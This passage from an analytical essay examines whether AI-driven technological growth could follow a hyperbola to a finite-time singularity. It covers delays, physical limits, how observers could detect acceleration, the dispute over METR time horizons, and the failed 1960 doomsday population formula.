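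For illustration, Li and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, so ε is 0.39, and start from a growth rate equivalent to doubling every four and a half months. Without a delay, the level becomes infinite after 16.65 months. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Doubling the logarithm squares the number, so a thousandfold improvement becomes a millionfold one and then a trillionfold one.

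The delay greatly slows early growth. Suppose technology stood still at level 1 for the three months before the start. Solved numerically, the delayed equation then reaches a level of only about 10 after 16.65 months, when the equation without a delay reaches infinity. The level doesn't pass a million until the fourth year.

The theorem depends on where the delay enters the equation. Li and colleagues warn that it does not cover systems with an extra feedback channel that acts instantly. No physical channel is instantaneous, but one with a delay of seconds could keep growth close to hyperbolic for much longer than one with a delay of three months.

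### Physical limits

A fixed delay prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time, but the growth rate can still rise forever. If delays were the only obstacle, growth could depart from the hyperbola without having reached a cap. The caps come from physics and engineering.

Sandberg points out that even a civilization that colonized space could not expand faster than light, so the volume within its reach would grow at most with the cube of the time elapsed. After t years of expansion at the speed of light, that volume would be growing at a rate of 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a thousand years. The growth of anything that needs a certain amount of space or matter per unit must eventually slow to match.

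The limits on information are looser. Sandberg cites the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of given size and energy can hold. For a mass of one kilogram and a size of one metre, the limit is about 10^43 bits. A one-terabyte drive holds about 8 × 10^12 bits, so storage could double roughly 100 more times before reaching the limit. At one doubling every 45 days, the speed cap in the earlier example, that would take a little over twelve years.

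Jafari and colleagues focus more on the limits of data centres, such as power, cooling, memory and bandwidth. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so a facility with a fixed power supply can erase only so many bits per second. If constraints like this put a fixed ceiling on f(A), each extra unit of technology takes at least some minimum time, so the integral in the blow-up condition is infinite and a blow-up is ruled out. Jafari and colleagues suggest that operators could also impose such ceilings by capping power or slowing systems down. But if more capable machines helped to build power stations, the ceiling would rise with A, perhaps fast enough to allow a blow-up in the equation again.

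The level cap could also be much lower than any limit set by the laws of physics. Ord's candidates for the cap include the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and gaps in the available training data. He objects to discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would reach perfect rationality, because it might stall well before that.

So the suspicion about asymptotic approach is correct for anything made of matter, energy or stored information. Change in these things has a limit, but we don't know how high it is.

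### Infinite on one scale and finite on another

Some measures can become infinite without anything physically impossible happening. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure starts at 10, rises to 20 in year 5, 100 in year 9 and 1,000 in year 9.9, and becomes infinite in year 10. This is the hyperbolic curve from the first table, multiplied by ten. Over the same ten years, the success rate rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%, its maximum.

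The same progress approaches an asymptote by one measure but is capped when expressed as a percentage. Ord makes this point using the mean time between failures, and compares such an infinity to the one at a black hole's horizon, which a change of coordinates removes. Most changes of scale don't remove the infinity. If a quantity becomes infinite at some date, for example, so does its logarithm. The asymptote disappears only on a scale that maps infinity to a finite number, as percentages do here.

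People who disagree about whether they are approaching an asymptote may just be using different measures. For example, the evaluation group METR publishes a widely used "time horizon", based on how long a task takes people and how reliably AI can complete it. Ord warns that an AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

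### Singularities as signs of regime change

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette argue that mathematical singularities never occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". One of their examples is a coin spinning on a table. It goes round faster and faster as it settles, and the ideal equations give it infinitely many rotations in a finite time. Air resistance and friction stop a real coin's acceleration short of infinity, but the coin still comes to rest abruptly.

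On this view, the blow-up date is useful because it shows roughly when the current pattern of growth must end, even if nobody knows what will end it. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) shows how precise the date can be. In its model, human engineers improve AI exponentially until it matches them, after which it improves itself with ε = 1. The formula becomes infinite 2.16 years after this handover. Because ε is 1, the AI's level passes a million times its handover value when a millionth of that time remains, which is about 68 seconds. If growth followed the hyperbola until it met a ceiling, any ceiling above a million times the handover value would stop it within those last 68 seconds.

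Kendiukhov makes a similar argument for defining the singularity by infinity. People disagree about which level of machine intelligence would count as a singularity, but a curve that goes to infinity passes every level they might choose.

However, the date is reliable only if growth keeps following the hyperbola. In the delayed model of Li and colleagues, growth leaves the hyperbola long before month 16.65, so nothing remarkable happens then. The idea also risks becoming impossible to refute. Johansen and Sornette count accelerating growth as evidence of a coming singularity, but they also took the slowdown in world population growth after 1970 as a sign that the transition had begun. Any prediction of this kind should specify in advance how close to the date the curve will follow the formula.

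### How far a hyperbola can fit

Even if growth never reaches the asymptote, it could follow the hyperbola to a very high level. Ord notes that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still fit across a very large range of capabilities, because it rises so steeply near the asymptote.

The size of the range depends on how far the generation time can fall. If each round multiplies the level of technology, A, by the same factor, hyperbolic growth requires the generation time to shrink in proportion to A^(−ε). So if the generation time can fall by a factor of R before it reaches its minimum, technology can grow by a factor of R^(1/ε) while the hyperbola fits. The table shows this growth if rounds initially take six months.

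| Shortest possible round | Fall in generation time | Growth on the hyperbola, ε = 1 | Growth on the hyperbola, ε = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 6-fold | 6-fold | about 100-fold |
| One day | 183-fold | 183-fold | about 630,000-fold |
| One minute | 263,000-fold | 263,000-fold | about 80 trillion-fold |

The hyperbola fits over a wider range when feedback is weaker, because technology has to improve more to shorten each round by a given amount. So a hyperbola could plausibly fit across many orders of magnitude if ε is moderate and rounds can shrink to a day or less, but this is doubtful if essential steps always take a month.

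These numbers affect how to read models that still produce singularities. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) simulates an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Calibrated to trends in AI progress, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. The result can matter even if output never becomes infinite, but its value as a warning depends on whether real feedback would be fast enough to keep the economy near the simulated curve for most of those years.

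Ord expects growth to change shape more than once. At first, technology grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and finally levels off below a ceiling. In the terms of the argument about inside observers, the asymptotic approach, the speed cap and the level cap would be something like successive stages of one history rather than rival outcomes.

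An observer who couldn't tell an asymptotic approach from capped change would then be unsure which stage growth had reached and how far it still had to go. That uncertainty is still large. In the table, with ε at 0.39, the hyperbola ends at a level of technology more than 6,000 times higher if the minimum round is a day than if it is a month.

Ord suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for training new models. If these times stopped falling while still measured in months, that would be good evidence that growth was about to stop being hyperbolic. If they were still halving, outsiders would at least know that the speed cap was further off.

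## Telling growth curves apart before the threshold is reached

A society that had tracked its technology for decades would enter the singularity with a long record of growth, and it would still have that record once it could no longer keep up. If the outcomes follow different curves, people might know which curve they were on before they lost the ability to measure it. The record could therefore be a counterexample to premise 4 of the argument, which is that inside observers have no evidence about their outcome apart from a speed they can no longer measure.

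Whether people could tell which outcome they were in depends on which growth curves they are comparing. Accelerating growth differs from steady growth from the start, so observers only need enough data to notice. But until growth levels off, it may look the same as growth that never will.

### Steady growth or accelerating growth

Li and colleagues use their model of randomly timed improvements to calculate how soon an ideal observer could detect acceleration. Improvements arrive at a constant average rate if growth is steady, but each one raises the rate by a fixed percentage if growth is accelerating. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows both the initial rate and that percentage. After a preset number of improvements, the observer must decide whether growth is steady or accelerating.

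Random waits vary a lot. About four in ten are less than half the average, so a few short waits in a row prove little. The evidence builds up faster than the record does, however. After k improvements the arrival rate has had k chances to rise, and the evidence in the next wait is roughly proportional to k². Adding up these contributions over n improvements gives a total proportional to n³, so a record twice as long contains eight times the evidence. Turning this around gives what Li and colleagues call the cube-root law. When each improvement raises the arrival rate only slightly, the number needed is about

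n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ = ε ln(1 + h)

Here h is the size of each improvement (0.01 for 1%), and ℓ is the amount each one adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate. The permitted chance of error determines z. For a 5% chance, z is 1.645, which makes the factor before the multiplication sign about 3.2. Halving ε raises the number of improvements needed by 59%.

Li and colleagues illustrate the law with the ε of 0.39 and the initial growth rate from their delay example. The last two columns of the table follow from their results.

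| Each improvement | Number needed | Average time to decision | Average time left | Level at decision | Arrival rate at decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 3.6 times the start | 1.7 times the start |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 17 times | 3 times |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 512 times | 11 times |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 100,000 times | 89 times |

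Larger improvements are easier to detect individually, but they arrive so rarely that the observer takes much longer to tell whether progress is accelerating. If progress comes in 1% steps, the observer can recognize acceleration with most of the time before the threshold still left. If it comes in doublings, the observer will have between 25 days and 12 weeks left in nine cases out of ten.

The size of the steps also determines whether people can recognize the acceleration before they fall behind. In the earlier worked example, ε was 0.5 and technology crossed the human-pace threshold at level 16, in year 2.14. With 1% improvements, the observer would need to see about 110 of the 279 improvements that come before the threshold, and could tell the curves apart around year 1.2. With 10% improvements, the observer would need about 25 of the 29. With doublings, the observer would need at least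 five, but only four come before the threshold. The growth equation doesn't specify the size of the steps, so it isn't enough to determine whether people would recognize the acceleration in time.

Real observers would do worse than this ideal one. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that someone who doesn't know the initial rate would need about 1.59 times as many improvements. For 1% improvements, that would delay the decision from 6.6 months to about nine. Their test also assumes that any acceleration started when the record did, and that the observer decides only once. An observer who repeated the test after every improvement would raise more false alarms.

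Deciding what counts as an improvement is also hard. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. The total fell to 719 the next day because of a sign error. Nobody knows how many improvements the manuscripts represent, or how large each one was. Li and colleagues warn that their numbers illustrate theorems and are not forecasts of AI development.

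### Slight acceleration and the time left

If the observer doesn't know ε, no record of fixed length can detect every possible acceleration. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and improvements are 1% each. After 130 improvements, the arrival rate has risen by only 1.3%, which chance variation would hide, yet growth would become infinite after about 54 years. By the cube-root law, detecting the acceleration would take nearly 1,500 improvements, or more than seven years. Any longer record would still miss accelerations with a small enough ε. Someone designing a test therefore has to choose the smallest acceleration worth detecting, and a negative result never shows that growth is exactly exponential.

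Small values of ε also make forecasts unreliable. One published estimate gives a 90% range of 0.727 to 2.094 for the ratio λ/β, and growth accelerates only if the ratio is above 1. Li and colleagues turn this range into a probability distribution and get a 74% chance of acceleration. If growth does accelerate, the median time to infinity is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. The average time is infinite because values of ε close to zero produce waits long enough to dominate the average.

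Even when ε is known, the uncertainty about when the blow-up will come stays a fixed share of the expected time left, as in the earlier worked example. Each improvement multiplies all future arrival rates by the same factor, so the remaining process is always a copy of the whole on a shorter timescale. With doublings and ε at 0.39, the blow-up is on average 19 months away at the start, and 90% of cases fall between 9.7 and 31.9 months. When the expected wait has shrunk to 19 days, the range is about 10 to 32 days.

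The current doubling time is therefore more useful than a calendar date for planning a response. Li and colleagues calculate that for a twelve-month response to have a 95% chance of being ready in time, it must begin while the next doubling is expected to take at least 5.6 months. In their illustration, the next doubling takes only 4.5 months when the record begins, so the deadline has already passed.

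### A ceiling seen from below

Distinguishing accelerating growth from an S-curve is a different problem, because the observer has to estimate a ceiling that may be far above any level reached so far. The logistic curve from the first table starts at level 1 with a ceiling K of 100, and it reaches its midpoint around year 46. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three measurements are enough to fix it. If the measurements are equally spaced in time and u₀, u₁ and u₂ are 1 divided by each level, the ceiling is

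K = (u₀ + u₂ − 2u₁) / (u₀u₂ − u₁²)

Early in the growth, the two terms in the denominator are almost equal. For measurements in years 0, 10 and 20, they are 0.1440 and 0.1400, so a small error in either one greatly changes the calculated ceiling. The table shows the ceiling an observer would calculate if the last of the three measurements were off by 5% and the other two were exact.

| Years measured | True level at the last | Ceiling if the last is 5% too low | Ceiling if the last is 5% too high |
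|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20 | 6.9 | 35 | none: infinite around year 50 |
| 0, 15, 30 | 16.9 | 66 | 189 |
| 0, 23, 46 | 50 | 89 | 113 |
| 0, 30, 60 | 80 | 93 | 107 |

In the top row, with an error of 5%, the estimated curve has a vertical asymptote instead of a ceiling. The formula gives a negative K, so the bracket in dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) is greater than 1 and the growth rate rises with the level instead of falling. By year 20 the true growth rate has fallen just 6% from its starting value, and the observer can learn about the ceiling only from that decline.

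More measurements would average out random errors but not errors the measurements share, such as those from a test that overrates every new machine. Even perfect data would leave some doubt if the observer allowed for other kinds of curve. An ordinary exponential with a growth rate of 0.096 a year stays within 2% of this logistic curve for the first 25 years.

A logistic curve gives some warning because its growth rate falls from the beginning, but growth that accelerates and then hits a cap may give none. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) describes the number of US patents as growing faster than exponentially until about 1860 and then settling into exponential growth. Someone who studied the record in 1850 would have been right that the growth rate was rising, but would have had no reason to expect the rise to stop ten years later.

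### The dispute over AI time horizons

Researchers have been arguing about these curves since METR published its time horizons in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a growth rate of about 1.2 a year.

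In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR argues for an exponential curve because linear and hyperbolic curves fit the data up to March 2025 much less well. METR rejected a logistic curve because growth showed no sign of slowing. It added that small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" when only the left side of a logistic curve is fitted, as in the table above.

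The trend then seemed to speed up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. *METR Time Horizons* used the new estimates to calculate that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The speed-up could mean that ε is above zero, but a single jump from one steady growth rate to another would look much the same. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method, took up a sizable share of spending on computing.

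A few weeks later, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) made the case for an S-curve. It fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, so on this fit the slowdown had already begun. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

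Those numbers are not a fair comparison, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimizing squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimized errors in the horizon's logarithm. Under Ge and colleagues' method, missing a two-hour horizon by 20 minutes counts 25 times as much as mistaking a one-minute horizon for five minutes, so the last few models largely determine the fit.

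New data soon ruled out this curve. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its midpoint, and GPT-5, released two months after the curve's estimated midpoint, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end was above the ceiling. Extending the exponential hadn't worked well either. In January Cotra had calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and had guessed 24 to allow for a faster recent pace. By March that guess already seemed much too low.

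Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model that multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic abilities and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. Its forecasts matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), exponential growth had continued on tasks whose results a computer can check. So this forecast failed too, at least for those tasks. Ge and colleagues had allowed that another breakthrough could keep growth going, but without a definition of a breakthrough, that exception could excuse almost any failed forecast.

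Ge and colleagues' model resembles Kurzweil's explanation of exponential progress, which Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe as a cascade of S-curves in which each technology levels off and a new one takes over. Unlike Kurzweil, Ge and colleagues assume that the supply of new S-curves might run out. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements like this are about how history works rather than about the technology. That seems right here, since a record of past S-curves can't show whether another is coming.

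*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis from 2026, fitted four trends to METR's results. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts of when AI would reach a given 50% horizon.

| Trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
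| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The reanalysis also included a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date barely differed from the one the analyst had assumed beforehand, so the data contained almost no information about it. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that an exponential or something slightly faster would probably fit best if the data went back to 2019. When the analyst added the older models, the four trends still fitted about equally well, although none matched a bend in the data around 2024.

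The measurements are also far less precise than in the 5% example. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Because the correction mostly affected the latest points, it changed the bend in the curve, which is where a ceiling would show. By May 2026 the best models had nearly saturated the tasks, and METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

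The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As models cross an easy stretch of the scale, their progress will seem to speed up and then slow down even if their underlying ability improves steadily. This can't explain the fast growth of 2025 and 2026, because the leading models were already past 30 minutes by then. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute the exponential trend in the horizons themselves.

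Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more general objection that calling growth exponential requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature, and no such scale exists for AI capability. This is a serious problem for estimating ε for capability in general, but it matters less for predicting when AI will be able to do a particular kind of task.

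Different kinds of work may also follow different curves. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. This slower growth is a better argument against the exponential than the ratios are, though four months is a short record.

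The evidence for acceleration is strongest at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI progress there is running at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. In the ideal experiment with 1% improvements, the observer could recognize acceleration once the arrival rate had risen by about two-thirds, so a true doubling would be more than enough, but a rise to 1.3 times the historical rate would not. Even the people with the best view of the process were unsure how fast it was going. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

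### What the record can settle by the time people fall behind

How much a past record helps depends on whether people's limit is a growth rate or a fixed amount of change per year. Neither steady exponential growth nor a logistic curve can cross a growth-rate threshold from below, so someone who crosses one knows without a statistical test that the growth rate has risen.

If the limit is a fixed amount, steady and slowing growth can outpace people too, so there are more possibilities to tell apart from the record. In the earlier examples with a limit of one unit a year, the hyperbolic curve outpaced people after 6.8 years. It had then reached level 3.2, while the exponential and logistic curves were both at about 2, so reasonably good measurements would be enough to distinguish it from both. The logistic curve outpaced people around year 25, when an exponential still fits it to within 2%.

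| Curves to tell apart | Threshold is a growth rate | Threshold is an amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic approach and steady exponential growth | Only the first crosses it | Possible beforehand, unless ε is small or improvements are large |
| Asymptotic approach and a logistic curve | Only the first crosses it | Possible beforehand, unless ε is small |
| Steady exponential growth and a logistic curve | Neither crosses it | Very difficult before the midpoint |
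| Asymptotic approach and acceleration that meets a cap later | Impossible until the cap takes hold | Impossible until the cap takes hold |

The table leaves out displacement because a growth curve doesn't show who is doing the work. Premise 4 is too strong for the growth curves, since past data can sometimes rule out steady or slowing growth. But the bottom row matters most to people who have just watched change accelerate past them. Their record may show that growth was hyperbolic up to the threshold, but it would be the same whether growth was going to hit a cap a month later or had no cap.

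## The population curve that was due to become infinite in November 2026

World population growth was hyperbolic for a long time and then stopped being so. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They wrote that population would "approach infinity" on that date if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. The date has now passed, so we can check when people living through that growth could have known that population would stop following the curve.

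### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to copy another. The usual model at the time was logistic. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. The three argued that humans are different because they can communicate and join forces against nature, so that each extra person may improve conditions for the rest. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, and the best fit was

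N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. In the notation used for technology, the growth exponent ε is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, and the growth rate is

g = 0.99 / (2026.87 − t)

Each doubling of the population takes about half the time left before the curve becomes infinite. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling time as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

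The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years. That margin runs until spring 2032, so an uneventful 13 November could not by itself refute the formula.

According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his own day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Von Foerster and his colleagues put their own error at about ten years. Each of these errors is between an eighth and a little over a quarter of the time then left before the date. As in the model of Li and colleagues, the uncertainty shrank only about as fast as the time remaining. But all four forecasts assume that growth will keep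 following the formula, which nobody could check in advance.

### Replies at the time

Many readers couldn't tell whether the paper was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick, according to MacEachern (2026) in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, defended it without stepping out of character. He wrote a withering reply to one letter before the editors told him the letter was a joke. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in a doomsday in 2026 and expected some form of regulation to keep population within bounds.

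Keay, a physicist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, raised a serious objection in *Future Of The Human Race* in October 1961. The formula ignores the fifteen to twenty years between a person's birth and the birth of their children. Keay thought this delay would postpone doomsday slightly, but a fixed delay in the feedback generally removes the infinity altogether, as it does in the delayed equation for AI research.

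Demographers preferred to project birth and death rates separately. The argument continued in *Science* until at least April 1962, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published a piece on the difference between "projections" and "forecasts" (Umpleby lists the full exchange in *Papers on World Population*). Their original claim was sound as a conditional, since population would have exploded if it had kept growing in the same way.

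### When the record left the curve

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' 2024 estimates. The growth rates are yearly averages over each period, and the populations are for the end of each period.

| Period | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, UN | Population, formula | Population, UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1970–80 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
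| 1980–90 | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2000–10 | 4.6% | 1.3% | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2010–20 | 8.9% | 1.2% | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2020–25 | 26% | 0.9% | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

For about fifteen years after the paper came out, population grew faster than the doomsday formula predicted. The recorded growth rate fell below the formula's in about 1975, 51 years before the predicted date. By then there were some 12% more people than the formula predicted, so even with slower growth the population stayed above the curve until about 1994, less than 33 years before the predicted date. The shortfall did not exceed the formula's typical error of 7% until about 1998.

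This explains why writers disagree about when the formula failed. Sandberg writes that population has not fitted the hyperbola since 1970. MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the formula's prediction in 1994. The later dates are about right for the number of people, while 1970 is closer for the growth rate.

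People who watched only the totals could easily be misled. Population's lead over the formula was largest when the two growth rates crossed, because it grew until then and shrank afterwards. James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" appeared in *Science* in July 1975, at almost exactly that moment. Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" followed there in September 1987. Population was indeed about 7% ahead, but it was growing at roughly 1.8% a year and the formula needed 2.5%, so it was about to fall behind.

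Demographers noticed sooner because they were counting births. In 1978, 48 years before the predicted date, Amy Tsui and Donald Bogue published *Declining World Fertility*.

An observer with only population totals could also have noticed early, without fitting a curve, that growth was no longer heading for infinity. On a hyperbola with ε close to 1, the growth time 1/g equals the time left, so it should shrink by about ten years every decade. The recorded growth time was 49 years in the 1960s, 54 in the 1970s, 55 in the 1980s and 68 in the 1990s. Someone who added each figure to the middle of its decade would have predicted infinity in 2014, then in 2029, then in 2040 and then in 2063. The predicted date moved back by more than ten years each decade, so it was getting further away.

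World population has instead grown by between 840 and 880 million in every decade since 1980. That is close to a straight line, which is what a cap on the speed dA/dt would produce. The UN's 2024 projections have the total peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, which would make it more like a cap on the level, but nobody could tell that from the totals since 1980. The evidence for a peak comes from birth rates and the ages of people now alive.

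### Why the feedback broke

Kremer's 1993 model gives a reason for the hyperbola and also shows where it could break. Sandberg sets out the equations. Let L be the number of people and A the level of technology. Output is

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

with α between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of people less than doubles output, since there is only so much land. Kremer then assumes that output per person, Y/L, stays at subsistence level, so any extra food soon becomes extra people. Finally, technology improves in proportion to the number of people who might have ideas and to the stock of ideas they can build on:

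dA/dt = BLA

Holding Y/L constant in the first equation makes L proportional to A^((1−α)/α). If α is one third, for example, technology that is 1% better supports about 2% more people. The growth rate of population is therefore (1−α)/α times that of technology, and the growth rate of technology is BL. Putting these together gives

dL/dt = [B(1−α)/α] L²

which is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1. Kremer tested the prediction and found that the growth rate of population had indeed been roughly proportional to its size through most of history.

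The assumption about subsistence failed. Women had an average of about five children in the early 1960s and have about 2.2 now, and most of the extra output has gone into higher incomes instead of more people. Von Foerster had considered smaller families but, as Cohen told Gibbs, hadn't allowed for people choosing to have them. The paper calls for a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children, and mentions heavy taxes on larger families as one suggestion. Families have shrunk to nearly that size, mostly by choice, although some governments, notably China's, used coercion.

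In November 1960 one reader, a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, predicted this in a letter to von Foerster, which MacEachern found in his papers. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". She was middle-aged, with two teenage daughters, and pregnant again against her wishes. Her forecast did better than the formula, and she based it on what she knew about the women around her. She could not have learned that from two thousand years of population estimates, so her letter is a small counterexample to the premise that inside observers have only the speed of change to go on.

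If Kremer's equation for ideas still holds, smaller families remove the asymptote from the technology curve as well as from the population curve. While population rises in a straight line, the growth rate of technology, BL, keeps rising, but technology stays finite at every date. If population then levels off, so does BL, and technology grows exponentially.

That conclusion depends on all ideas coming from people. Li and colleagues remark that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. In this hypothesis, software does the research, so the number of children people have no longer limits the size of the research workforce.

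### Later curves and later dates

Researchers kept looking for a date after the 1960 formula failed. In 2001 Johansen and Sornette fitted population, economic output and stock-market data and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. Sandberg explains that their formula allows growth to oscillate faster and faster as the date approaches, as some materials do before they break. In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047.

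Other data give different dates. Bellina and colleagues fit hyperbolas to two lists of milestones in the history of the universe and life, and get 2029 from one and 2027 from the other. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins's sequence of "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thinking, converges on 2053, though Sandberg notes that Hawkins had only five data points.

None of these dates deserves much confidence. The time left before a hyperbola reaches infinity is 1/(εg), so an error in either ε or g changes the date. If world output is growing at 3% a year, it becomes infinite in 33 years with ε = 1 and in 67 years with ε = 0.5. Estimating ε requires a long record, and the older part of any such record is mostly guesswork. For instance, the 1960 formula gives 95 million people at the time of Christ, whereas most later estimates are two or three times as high.

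A longer record also makes it less clear that a single curve applies. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko finds from data covering 10,000 BC to 2023 that population at first grew exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every 3,000 years, and that growth became hyperbolic only around 1700. The hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030 and implies growth of about 14% in 2023, when actual growth was 0.9%, so it can describe only the period before growth slowed. Hanson's exponential modes, which never reach infinity, also fitted world output better than a hyperbola did.

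Fits to milestones also depend on who chooses them, as Kurzweil's chart did. Sandberg warns that people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to look for one. Modis and Kurzweil reached opposite conclusions from the same list. Modis fitted an S-curve with the present near its midpoint, while Kurzweil found that the rate of major change was doubling every decade.

Bellina and colleagues add that their own population model, in which growth depends on the number of possible pairs of people, never reaches infinity if time advances in fixed steps. The continuous and stepwise versions give increasingly different results as the supposed singularity approaches, which is when a forecaster needs them to agree.

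### Why people could see it

By the time the predicted date arrived, the prediction was mostly a curiosity. The BBC asked the mathematician Sarah Hart about the end of the world, and she explained the paper on Radio 4 the day before the date (Hart, 2026, *News just in*). Gibbs noted that many countries now worry about having too few births.

People could see that population had left the curve because it never grew too fast for them to count. Its growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, when the growth time was still about fifty years. Many countries hold a census every ten years, so statisticians could take several readings while the growth rate was changing. They also agreed on what they were counting, since the unit, one person, was the same in 1960 and in 2025.

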